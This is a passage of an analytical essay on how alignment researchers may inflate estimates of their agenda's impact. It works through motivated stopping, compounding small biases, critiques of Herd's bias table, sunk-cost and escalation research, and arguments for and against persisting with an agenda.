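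Suppose that the critique, fairly weighed, should halve the researcher's odds that her method will work in more capable models, which lowers her probability from 0.5 to 0.33. She then thinks of a good reply, which doubles the odds and restores the 0.5. The critic has an equally good rejoinder, which lowers it to 0.33 again, and she could find an answer to that as well. Her estimate will be 0.5 if she stops after a reply and 0.33 if she stops after an objection, even if she makes no mistake at any step. She is likely to stop after a reply, because that is when the discomfort goes away.

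She could in principle correct for this. If she has good reason to expect a rejoinder, she should lower her estimate somewhat before she hears it. But she would have to notice where she stopped, and Herd points out that people later remember a conclusion more clearly than the reasoning behind it. After six months she may remember only that she looked into the critique and had an answer.

The evidence for motivated stopping is weaker than the evidence for selective reading. Taber and Lodge found that people spent less time on arguments they liked than on others, which fits the idea, but the differences were a matter of seconds. Herd only suspects that stopping plays a large part in reasoning about complex questions. This is plausible because a question such as whether an agenda will reduce risk has no clear point at which to stop investigating.

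In the end, the researcher lowers her 0.5 to 0.45, which reduces her estimate for the whole chain from 6 per cent to 5.4. She can truthfully say that she read the critique carefully, found real mistakes in it and changed her mind a little. A disinterested reader might have settled on 0.35, which would give 4.2 per cent. Like the people who opposed the free-speech law slightly less after endorsing it, she changed her view as far as the reasons she considered supported, without realising how much she had influenced which reasons those were.

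### Small errors in one direction

An impact estimate usually involves many such judgments. In a comment on a blog post about scientific conflicts of interest, a consultant described what can happen when they all lean the same way. In the 1990s the consultant did some work for a start-up developing a medical device and published an analysis of the device's cost-effectiveness. The people at the company were honest and never applied pressure, and the contract gave them no right to review publications in advance. But they paid very well and provided good dinners and trips to nice places.

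About ten years after the relationship ended, the consultant reread the article and saw that the choices made "at virtually every decision point" in the design and the estimates had favoured the device. Each choice had little effect on the result, but together they had turned the supposed base case into something closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed the bias because each estimate was reasonable by itself. At the time, the consultant had sincerely believed the analysis was objective.

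This is one person's recollection, and someone who has come to worry about conflicts of interest may see shading in choices that were merely debatable. But people seldom invent stories of this kind against themselves, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If the alignment researcher raises each of her four probabilities by 15 per cent, her chain becomes

0.69 × 0.575 × 0.575 × 0.46 ≈ 0.105

Raising all four numbers by 15 per cent has increased her estimate from 6 per cent to 10.5 per cent, 1.75 times as high, and a reviewer would struggle to object to any of the four. If she had instead raised two of them by 15 per cent and lowered the other two by 15 per cent, the product would be about 5.7 per cent, close to the original 6 per cent.

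A pessimist who instead lowers each of the original numbers by 15 per cent gets 3.1 per cent, less than a third of the enthusiast's figure. Yet their widest disagreement about any one step is between 0.69 and 0.51. They could go through every step, agree that all of each other's numbers are defensible, and still have estimates that would justify quite different careers.

The more quantities an impact estimate multiplies, the less a researcher has to inflate each one to get the answer she wants. In a model that multiplies 20 quantities, raising each by 3 per cent raises the result by about 80 per cent. Hardly anyone could detect a 3 per cent bias in her own judgment, or defend a number in an alignment model to within 3 per cent.

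### Herd's estimate of the total

Herd has tried to estimate how much distortion the stages produce together. Herd knows of no study that measures the whole process, so the estimate combines laboratory findings with guesses. It treats the bias at each stage as a Bayes factor, so a bias of 1.12 in evaluating evidence, for instance, multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion by 1.12.

Herd adds one stage before the others, choosing how to frame the question. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of a disaster from AI, listed six things that would all have to happen and arrived at about 5 per cent. Nate Soares listed things that would all have to go right and put the risk above 90 per cent. Both reasoned carefully, but a long list of necessary conditions tends to make the outcome that depends on them look unlikely. The researcher's four steps have the same effect. If she had instead listed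 all the ways her work might help, she would probably have reached a more optimistic estimate.

The calculation also includes each stage a second time to account for the biases of people the reasoner trusts. These people pass on some of their own bias when they recommend, judge and restate articles.

| Stage | Very careful reasoner | Careful selector of evidence | Typical thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
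| Framing the question | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Framing, through trusted people | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selection, through trusted people | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Evaluation, through trusted people | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Memory, through trusted people | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
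| Product | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 |
| Product after adjustment | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 |
| A belief that deserves 50 per cent becomes | 58 per cent | 69 per cent | 86 per cent |

Herd thinks few people in the field are as careful as the first column assumes, and offers the second as a caricature of an average scientist. A fourth column, for a motivated person in an echo chamber, reaches 97 per cent.

The typical thinker's column is easy to recompute. The person's own biases multiply to

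1.25 × 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 2.926

and the biases that come through other people to

1.25 × 2 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 3.08

which together give 9.01. Herd then allows for the fact that the biases won't all push in the same direction, using a guessed correlation of 0.7. The printed figures fit a rule that keeps 70 per cent of whatever exceeds 1:

1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.61

Odds of 6.61 to 1 correspond to a probability of 87 per cent. (Herd prints 86, apparently because the table cuts off decimals instead of rounding.)

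This adjustment is hard to justify. Take a bias of the same strength *against* an agenda, which would divide the odds by 9.01. The rule turns that into a division by only about 2.6, and a belief that deserves 50 per cent falls to 27 per cent. A mirror image of the favourable case would have fallen to 13. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so it is more natural to shrink the logarithm by 30 per cent, which means raising the product to the power 0.7. That gives

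9.01^0.7 ≈ 4.66

or a belief of 82 per cent, and it treats optimists and pessimists alike. The change matters little in the first two columns, where it gives 58 and 68 per cent.

There is a deeper difficulty in treating laboratory measurements as Bayes factors. Herd takes the 1.12 for evaluation from the finding that people rate agreeable evidence around 12 per cent higher. How far such a tilt moves a belief depends on how much evidence there is to tilt. Suppose the arguments for an agenda would multiply its odds by 10 and the arguments against would divide them by 10, so that a fair reader stays where she began. A reader who gives the favourable side 12 per cent more weight, on the logarithmic scale, ends up with her odds multiplied by

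10^1.12 / 10 = 10^0.12 ≈ 1.32

If each side's arguments shifted her odds by only a factor of 2, the same tilt would multiply those odds by 1.09. With a factor of 100, it would multiply them by 1.74. Herd's 1.12 falls within this range, but a rating scale can't show where in the range a particular person belongs.

The 1.9 for selecting evidence has a similar problem. It comes from Hart and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.92, which measures how people choose articles, not how much the articles change their minds. Someone who reads six articles in roughly that proportion will read four on her own side and two on the other. If each article shifts the odds toward its side by a factor of 1.4, the two surplus articles multiply them by 1.96, close to Herd's figure. If the factor is 1.1, the effect is only 1.21, and if she reads twelve articles with a factor of 1.4, it is 3.8. The effect could also be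 close to nothing for a reader who knows her reading was one-sided and allows for it.

Herd raises a further doubt about this number. Experts usually know the main arguments in their field already, so for them selection mostly means choosing which ones to take seriously, and nobody has measured that well. The numbers for framing have no data behind them, and Herd calls them a "pure wild guess". The social terms rest on the rough idea that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. They are also among the most influential numbers in the table, as the typical thinker's result shows when the doubtful assumptions come out one after another:

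| Version of the typical thinker's column | Total factor | A belief that deserves 50 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Herd's calculation | 6.61 | 87 per cent |
| With the adjustment made as a power | 4.66 | 82 per cent |
| Also without the social terms | 2.12 | 68 per cent |
| Also without framing | 1.81 | 64 per cent |
| Also with nearly balanced reading (1.1 in place of 1.9) | 1.24 | 55 per cent |

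The last row probably underestimates the real bias, because leaving out framing and trusted colleagues assumes they have no influence, and they must have some. But the row does show how much of the headline figure comes from numbers that nobody has measured.

Multiplication may also overstate the factors at the top of the range. If Kunda is right that people can believe only what they can justify, strong contrary evidence should limit how far the stages can build on one another, but the calculation includes no such limit. The larger factors are therefore hard to believe when the evidence is clear. They are easier to believe for impact claims, where someone can make a respectable case for almost any number between 1 and 20 per cent.

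Herd looks for support in American politics, where one survey found a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen. The gap is large, but it measures how many people agree with a statement, which doesn't show how far bias has moved any one person's belief. Republicans and Democrats also get their news from different places and trust different institutions, so the gap can't isolate the effect of wanting an answer. Herd acknowledges that this comparison, too, is rough.

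Herd rightly presents the calculation as an informed guess and invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Herd does stand behind the claim that biases compound when people reason about complex questions. This is credible because the stages feed into one another and the same hopes are present at each. The compounding can also make people too pessimistic, since a researcher can be just as attached to a reputation for seeing how bad things are. It also doesn't show that everyone should become less confident. Some readers who replied to Herd had tested their calibration and found that they were underconfident.

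The researcher's original number shows how much the total matters. If her agenda really deserves 6 per cent, she would believe about 30 per cent under Herd's factor for a typical thinker, but about 7 per cent under the most sceptical version of the same column.

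## Sunk costs and escalating commitment

The researcher who put her agenda's chances at 6 per cent has given it four years, and those years are one reason she wants it to work. In principle, this sunk cost should affect neither her plans nor her forecast, but in experiments, past spending often seems to affect both. Someone may expect her project to fail but continue because stopping would hurt, or she may continue because what she has already put in has made her too optimistic. Either mistake can waste years, but only misplaced optimism inflates her impact claim.

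### The plane that was nearly finished

The best-known evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), in which Arkes and Blumer gave short scenarios to American college students. In one, the student runs an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90 per cent complete, another firm begins selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the budget to finish the plane. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had spent nothing on the plane and an employee proposed building it with the company's last $1 million of research funds. Only 10 of them said they would start.

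Arkes and Blumer then gave the two stories to new groups and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among the 76 students told that the company had already spent the money and 34 among the 82 told that it hadn't. This result matters more than the first for anyone judging an agenda, because it concerns a belief about success. It is also much less certain, since the published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval for the difference from almost zero to about 14 points.

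Past spending had a far larger effect on the decision than on the forecast. It multiplied the odds of a yes by about 29, but multiplied the estimated odds of success by only

(0.41 / 0.59) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 1.35

Optimism therefore can't explain most of the decisions. Many students were presumably willing to finish a plane they thought would probably fail. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether people continued because their estimate was higher or raised their estimate because they had decided to continue.

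A factor of 1.35 still matters. If four years of work multiplied the odds a researcher gave her agenda by that much, she would give it a probability of about 8 per cent when it deserved 6, and a higher one if the factor applied separately to each step of her chain.

The figure of 1.35 probably reflects some justified optimism as well as bias, though. In the first story, a final $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for a $1 million plane that nobody has begun. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and tried a version in which the proposed plane would cost $10 million. Again only 10 of 60 students would start it. But this company would have to spend ten times as much as the first one, so no version kept both the remaining cost and the finished product the same. They also repeated only the decision question, not the estimate of success.

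Sunk costs also swayed students when the project belonged to someone else. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, as Acme Airlines, 37 of 58 students would finish the plane and 2 of 37 would start it. The share who would finish it was smaller than before, but still a majority. A funder or new colleague who has put nothing into an agenda may therefore also find it hard to ignore what others have put into it.

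### Losses and waste

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, is one explanation for this behaviour. It holds that people measure outcomes from a reference point, and that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone already far below her reference point would therefore suffer little from another failure but gain a great deal from a success that brought her back up.

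An invented example shows how strong this could be. Suppose an agenda's success would be worth five years of work, and another year of trying costs one. Anyone who simply counts years should try if the chance of success in that year is above 20 per cent, whatever she has spent before. Now suppose instead that gains and losses feel like the square root of their size. A newcomer who tries for a year will end up either four years ahead or one year behind. If *p* is the chance of success, she will try when

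*p* × √4 > (1 − *p*) × √1

which requires a chance above 33 per cent. A researcher who has already spent four years, and still measures from the day she began, is four years behind if she stops. If she goes on, she will either break even or end up five years behind. She will go on when

(1 − *p*) × √5 < √4

which requires only about 11 per cent. The two of them could agree that the chance is 20 per cent, and the newcomer would stay away while the veteran carried on. The veteran's forecast is as good as the newcomer's, so asking her for an honest probability wouldn't reveal the problem.

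Prospect theory doesn't explain why a past loss should be so painful to accept. Arkes and Blumer think people hate to appear wasteful, and that stopping means admitting waste. They asked 89 students to imagine they had cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, but could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 would eat the $3 one.

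Dislike of waste can also make people turn down something good. In another scenario, a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers it an excellent press for $10,000. When the company had spent the money on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had spent the money on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 would, even though the competitor's press was better than the company's current one by the same proportion in both versions. Some explained that they already had a good new press that had cost a lot. A researcher who has just spent a year building a tool may be similarly reluctant to adopt a colleague's better one.

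Other parts of the 1985 paper are weaker than their reputation suggests. In a scenario common in textbooks, students imagine that they have bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expect to enjoy more, and then discover that both are on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54 per cent) chose Michigan. But Arkes and Blumer also asked 86 students to imagine winning a free trip to either place, and 44 of them (51 per cent) chose Michigan too. Perhaps many of them took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, in which case the scenario is little evidence of a sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer also used this scenario to test whether studying economics helps people ignore sunk costs. About a third of the students chose Michigan whether or not they had taken a course, but this may be a poor test of what the course had taught them.

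In their field experiment, which used real money, they sold season tickets for a university theatre at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each of the discounted groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis included only 54 people and the one-sided tests only just reached significance.

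### Responsibility for a bad result

Barry Staw studied a related problem nine years earlier in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked business students to act as the financial head of a company and give $10 million to one of its two divisions. They then saw five more years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The chosen division did badly for some students and well for others. A comparison group went through the same exercise but learnt that somebody else had made the first choice. Staw found that people gave a failing division much more money when they had chosen it themselves.

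Later attempts to replicate this have had mixed success. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) analysed responses from 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of the effect. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But only about half of them received bad news about the earlier choice, so the crucial comparison relied on fewer than 365 responses.

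Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. They dropped it because it wasn't part of Staw's hypothesis and because writing might affect memory. The omission could matter, since Staw thought people escalate to justify themselves. Researchers regularly justify their agendas in grant applications and in the introductions to papers, so Staw's original procedure is closer to their situation. Nobody knows whether the missing step explains the different result.

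FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, classes this attempt as a failure and another, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers fixed their plans in advance, found partial support. An older attempt, Singer and Singer's *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (1986), failed in a different way. It used only Staw's condition of high responsibility and bad news, and some participants cut the failing division's funds while the rest split the money about evenly.

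The clearest support comes from a German group. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, ran four experiments in which everyone received bad news. In the first, the effect of responsibility disappeared once participants had asked for more information, which the experimenters then didn't provide. In the other three it persisted. Participants could put up to €20 million back into the failing division:

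| Experiment | People who had chosen the division (€ million) | People who had not (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Third | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 7.7 |

People who had made the first choice reinvested between 17 and 33 per cent more than those who hadn't, but this doesn't show that they invested too much. Schultze and colleagues point out that experimenters usually can't say what the right amount would be in these scenarios, so they use people who didn't make the choice as a roughly impartial standard.

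Comparing people who chose a failing division with people who had no say can make responsibility appear to increase investment when it doesn't. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008) noted that people who choose a division nearly always prefer it, while a group that had no say includes some people who would have chosen the other one. Suppose everyone who prefers the failing division would give it €12 million, and everyone who prefers its rival would give the failing division €6 million. The choosers would average €12 million and an evenly mixed comparison group €9 million, even if responsibility had no effect. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had no say but preferred the failing option persisted about as much as those who had chosen it, and that responsibility had no additional effect once preference was taken into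 account.

The self-selection problem applies here too. A researcher who keeps backing her agenda after a bad result may have rated it higher than outsiders did all along, so her persistence alone doesn't show that being responsible for the agenda has changed her judgment.

Schultze and colleagues also studied how people choose and judge information after learning that an investment is failing. They offered participants expert reports for and against investing further. People who had made the failing choice picked a balanced set, whereas Hart and colleagues found across many other studies that people prefer information they agree with. Losses may make people more willing to hear criticism. But when participants in the third experiment rated the reports for credibility, relevance and expertise, those who had made the choice rated the reports that supported continuing more favourably, by about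 0.4 points on an 11-point scale. People who hadn't made the choice showed no such bias. The bias accounted for roughly a third of the extra reinvestment.

The fourth experiment found a similar gap between the groups, but it was unclear which group was biased. Compared with ratings from a separate neutral sample, the responsible group's readings were close to balanced, while the others' leaned towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues suspect that their neutral ratings were slightly off. Either way, the two groups read the same reports differently, and this affected how much they spent.

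For an alignment researcher, a biased reading of the evidence is more worrying than a reluctance to quit. A researcher who carries on to avoid a painful loss may know that the agenda's prospects are poor and admit it if asked, whereas one who has read the evidence too favorably will sincerely think the prospects are good.

### When only a little work remains

The plane in Arkes and Blumer's story was 90 per cent complete, and the company had spent 90 per cent of the money. Students might have wanted to finish it because of the money already spent (the sunk-cost effect) or because little work remained (the completion effect). Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, note that some researchers think earlier studies often confused the two effects.

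In experiments published in 1993, Conlon and Garland varied the money already spent on a project independently of how complete it was. The degree of completion strongly influenced whether people would continue, while the amount spent had little effect. Garland and Conlon argued in 1998 that as a project advances, finishing it gradually becomes a goal of its own and crowds out people's original reasons for starting it.

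Being nearly finished can be a good reason to continue. If a result is worth five months of work and only one month remains, a 20 per cent chance of success is enough to justify that month. With nine months remaining, even certain success would not justify continuing. It is a mistake to give being nearly finished more weight than the reduction in remaining work justifies, as when someone finishes a tool that nobody will use.

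The completion effect probably applies better to projects than to agendas. A paper or a piece of software can be 90 per cent complete, but nobody knows what 90 per cent of an interpretability agenda would look like. Still, an agenda consists of projects, and one of them is usually nearly finished. Even if each paper is worth finishing, a researcher can decide each spring to finish the current one before reconsidering her direction, start another while waiting for reviews, and reach her eighth year without ever making a decision about the agenda.

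### Spending years instead of dollars

Researchers invest mostly time and mental effort, whereas the classic experiments were about money. Dilip Soman reported in 2001 that sunk costs have less effect when people have spent time than when they have spent money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) revisits this finding. If Soman is right, a researcher who has spent four years on an agenda should find it easier to abandon than would a company that has spent the equivalent in salaries. But she may also have given up money by turning down a better-paid job.

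Studies disagreed for a long time about whether mental effort acts as a sunk cost. One experiment found that people stuck with a product more often if choosing it had taken more thought, but a series of direct replications failed. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, then used a task that required real work. Participants decided whether to invest in small "projects", each with a stated chance of success between 40 and 60 per cent. To invest, they had to solve an arithmetic problem under time pressure. Some projects then required a second problem, and participants could continue or give up. Getting the sums right did not affect the outcome.

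Past effort appeared to make a large difference. For a project with a 50 per cent chance of success, the fitted model implies that a typical participant in the first experiment would invest 75 per cent of the time if she had done no work on it and 93 per cent if she had already solved a problem. In the second experiment, the increase was from 62 to 93 per cent. After earlier effort, 84 per cent of the 36 people in the first experiment and 92 per cent of the 89 in the second were more willing to invest.

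But the choices being compared differ in other ways. A participant facing the first problem knew that the project might require another, whereas a participant facing the second was about to finish. Continuing was therefore more worthwhile than starting, even for someone who ignored sunk costs. Participants also reached a project's second problem only if they had chosen to start the project, so the later choices come from occasions when they were already inclined to invest.

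Comparing people who had solved an easy first problem with people who had solved a hard one avoids most of this, because both groups were at the same stage. The effect was much narrower in this comparison, since a harder first problem made people more willing to continue only when the next problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that practice or confidence might have contributed, and that their design can't fully separate effort from time. Their results suggest that having started matters a good deal, and more than the amount already invested. If this held for research, a researcher's first year on an agenda would do more to keep them working on it than their fourth.

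### Results from many studies

Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect, from research published between 1976 and 2013, and found clear evidence that it exists. The size of the effect differs between decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. For things already paid for, the effect weakens with time. A research agenda is an unfinished project, and the evidence for such projects is less reassuring. In one early study that Roth and colleagues describe, investment rose and fell over several rounds without steadily declining.

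The average also includes studies with conflicting results. Diners at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant ate more slices when they had paid full price, but households in Zambia did not use a water purifier more when they had paid more for it. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when they decided whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when they made real choices. That result is a reason to be cautious about applying the scenario studies to careers.

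In the pooled data, the sunk cost effect was particularly strong among students and young people and weaker among older adults. Familiarity with economic decisions, for example through education, did not reliably reduce the effect, although individual studies disagree. One found that accountants and business students made better decisions than psychology students. Sleesman and colleagues' (2012) meta-analysis of escalating commitment treats sunk costs as only one cause, so a person could learn to disregard them entirely and still escalate for other reasons.

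### Other people's approval

One of those reasons is that people admire persistence. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so observers were rewarding people specifically for taking the sunk cost into account.

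In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants to test whether people see escalation as a sign of trustworthiness. They conclude that decision makers who escalate are trusted more, and that they do behave in a more trustworthy way towards others. Escalation was equally common in public and in private. The researchers suggest that people may have internalized the judgments they expect from others so thoroughly that they escalate even without an audience.

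A doctoral student has good reason to prefer a supervisor who won't abandon a project after one bad month, and a funder may feel the same about a grantee. If a researcher expects to lose their trust by leaving an agenda, she can weigh that loss without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because it is still in the future. But the loss is personal and has little to do with whether the agenda reduces risk. If she stays partly to protect her reputation, her colleagues shouldn't treat her staying as strong evidence that the agenda is promising.

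### From scenarios to careers

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and many took a few minutes. Participants had no expertise in building planes, no colleagues to disappoint, and nothing to lose if the imaginary company failed. A researcher has far more at stake, which could strengthen the effect, but she also has more reason to think carefully. The experiments don't show which of these matters more. Some evidence does come from professionals. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that earlier mistakes affected later escalation, and that persisting too long with a bad project had a different effect from dropping a good one too soon.

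Bad news is also much clearer in a scenario than in research. The students knew that a better plane was already on sale. An alignment researcher is more likely to learn that her method worked on three models and failed on a fourth, and she must decide whether the failure is evidence against her agenda or a quirk of the fourth model. She has more room than the students had to interpret the evidence in her favor, so the distortion of belief that Schultze and colleagues measured could well be larger in research. The reluctance to abandon a plainly inferior project may come up less often, because few alignment projects are plainly inferior.

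Past work can also be useful later. Where the imaginary airline had an unfinished plane, a researcher who has spent four years on an agenda has skills, code and a sense of which experiments fail, some of which would be worth less if she switched agendas. These can be legitimate reasons to stay. They also make the laboratory comparison between starting and continuing hard to apply to her, because a newcomer considering the same agenda would have more work to do and a lower chance of success. If she is keener to continue than the newcomer is to begin, sunk costs explain at most part of the difference.

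## When staying with an agenda is reasonable

A researcher's skills, code and collaborators make her more productive on her own agenda than she would be at first on another. How much this advantage should count depends largely on how long she has left to use it.

Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of useful work a year on her current agenda. She would produce 14 a year on a rival agenda, but only after spending a year retraining and producing nothing.

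| Years left | Total if she stays | Total if she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 28 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 |

With *T* years left, switching wins when

14 × (*T* − 1) > 10 × *T*

which means any period longer than three and a half years. The four years she has already spent don't appear in the formula. They matter only because they are the reason she now produces 10, and a colleague who needed eight years to reach the same level would face exactly the same choice. A newcomer who had to train for a year on either agenda would do better to pick the rival. So the veteran and the newcomer can agree about everything and still reasonably choose differently.

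For alignment researchers, *T* depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, since work finished afterwards may be too late. A researcher should stay if she expects it in three years but switch if she expects it in four. If she is unsure, she can use the average, provided she is confident that it won't arrive before she finishes the retraining year. An even chance of two or six years averages four, so switching again comes out ahead, 42 to 40.

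Hardly anyone can defend such a forecast to within a year, so a researcher who wants to stay can usually find a respectable forecast that justifies staying. She can also repeat this mistake. If she decides three times in a row that only three years remain, and the nine years pass without powerful AI, she will have produced 90 units, whereas switching early would have produced 112.

The other inputs are also uncertain. If she could produce 5 units while retraining, switching would produce more even over three years, by 33 units to 30. But the 14 is her estimate for an agenda she knows mostly from outside, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect less. If the true figure is 12, switching produces more only over a period longer than six years.

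Delay can also turn a bad decision to stay into a good one. With six years left she should switch, but if she puts it off for three years she should stay, because too little time remains for the retraining to be worthwhile. Her reasons for staying would then be sound, but they wouldn't show that she was right to wait.

### Gwern's defence of persistence

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that much supposed sunk-cost behaviour is sensible because real choices involve switching costs, investments that pay off later and things still to be learnt. Without these complications, someone who takes $6 when she could have $10, only because she took the $6 last time, is plainly making a mistake. Gwern also imagines a program that never commits the sunk-cost fallacy but never finishes anything, because it is too optimistic about new projects and always picks whichever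 looks best.

Past spending can also be evidence about the future. Gwern quotes the economist Preston McAfee and his colleagues, who point out that the amount already invested is irrelevant to the chance of success only in the special case where that chance never changes. Suppose a project will certainly succeed in one of its first six years, each equally likely. Its chance in the first year is 17 per cent, but after four years without success the chance in the fifth is 50 per cent, which makes that a bad time to quit.

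The evidence can equally count against continuing. Suppose an agenda has a 50 per cent chance of being workable, and that a workable agenda has a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year. After four years without one, the chance that it is workable has fallen to

0.5 × 0.8⁴ / (0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

and the chance of a breakthrough in the next year has fallen from 10 per cent to about 6. Most alignment agendas look more like this search than like the six-year project, because nobody knows that there is anything at the end.

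Gwern also doubts that sunk costs do individuals much harm. Researchers tested whether professional basketball coaches overuse underperforming players who were expensive to recruit, but they didn't show that the extra playing time lost any games. Other researchers gave people sunk-cost questions and a 34-item list of bad outcomes, ranging from renting a film and not watching it to bankruptcy. After they controlled for decision-making style, the correlation between the answers and the outcomes was only 0.13.

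That correlation is weak evidence of harmlessness. Gwern reports that answers to the sunk-cost questions were so inconsistent with one another that the measure was almost useless, and a measure that noisy would correlate weakly with anything. If its reliability were 0.2, for example, an observed correlation of 0.13 would correspond to a true one of about 0.3. The listed outcomes also cover harm to the person deciding, whereas an alignment researcher who stays too long may have a pleasant career while her funders and everyone else are worse off. Gwern accepts that sunk costs are probably a real problem in large organisations and that people honour them more readily when somebody else is paying, as is the case in a lot of alignment research.

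Gwern attributes what remains of the bias mostly to thoughtlessness, with people failing to consider the old project's value at all rather than overvaluing it. This may be true of theatre tickets, but it fits less well with Schultze and colleagues' finding that people read expert reports in a biased way. Alignment researchers think a great deal about the value of their agendas, so thinking more may not be enough to correct the bias.

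### Doody's defence of saving face

The philosopher Ryan Doody offers a bolder defence in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. Gwern mostly argues that people who seem to honour sunk costs are doing something else, whereas Doody thinks they often do honour them and that this can be reasonable.

Doody asks why someone who has bought a $100 opera ticket feels some pressure to go, even if they would rather stay at home that night, while someone who has rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it in bright sunshine. Both have wasted money. He argues that going to the opera hides the mistake, because nobody can see that the ticket-holder no longer wants to be there, whereas wearing the raincoat wouldn't hide it, because everyone can see the sun.

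According to Doody, people want to hide diachronic misfortune, his term for ending up worse off than they would have been had they chosen differently earlier. This can happen to someone who made no error. But people have to choose their collaborators on little evidence, and a choice that turned out badly looks like poor judgment, so it is reasonable to prefer a life story without such misfortune. Doody suggests that people have come to want that kind of story for its own sake, much as they like sweet things whether or not they need the calories.

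If he is right, alignment researchers should feel this pressure strongly. Outsiders can't easily see that an agenda isn't reducing risk, which makes it much more like boredom at the opera than like a sunny day. A researcher who carries on can still tell a story in which she chose well.

Doody considers the objection that this is concern for appearances and has nothing to do with sunk costs as such. His example is an opera ticket that will explode if it goes unused. Its owner has an excellent reason to go, but the reason isn't the $100 paid for the ticket. Doody replies that the explosion is an accidental addition, whereas the spending itself makes staying at home look like a mistake. He adds that if critics define honouring sunk costs narrowly enough to exclude concern for appearances, then hardly anyone ever does it, and there is no common fallacy to warn against.

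The reply may settle what to call the behaviour, but it doesn't help a researcher judge an agenda's impact. Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose primary aim is to make as much money as possible. The same reasoning applies to a researcher whose primary aim is to reduce risk as much as possible. Wanting to look like someone who chose well can be a reasonable motive for staying with an agenda, but it doesn't make AI safer.

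Kauppinen holds in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that honouring genuine sunk costs is irrational but that the past can still matter. In one example, a lawyer with a history of addiction must choose between two equally worthy charities. He has some reason to pick the one whose clients struggle with drugs, because his worst years would then have served a purpose. An alignment researcher might likewise choose, between two equally good agendas, the one that would give her last four years of work a purpose. That reason would concern what is good for her, so it wouldn't normally belong in a grant application.

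### Stubborn researchers in a group

Persistence can look more reasonable when we consider the whole field rather than one researcher. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In a passage quoted in *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, an experiment at noon shifts the probabilities to 0.51 for Lavoisier's theory and 0.49 for phlogiston, and soon afterwards every rational chemist has switched to Lavoisier's. Each chemist is right about which theory is more likely, but nobody is left working on a theory that still has almost an even chance of being true.

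A small model illustrates the harm this can do. Suppose there are 20 researchers and two agendas, exactly one of which can work, and each researcher on the workable agenda has an independent 10 per cent chance of making it succeed.

| Probability that the likelier agenda is the workable one | Chance of success if all 20 join it | Best division | Chance of success with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
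| 0.51 | 45 per cent | 10 and 10 | 65 per cent |
| 0.70 | 61 per cent | 14 and 6 | 68 per cent |
| 0.90 | 79 per cent | 20 and 0 | 79 per cent |

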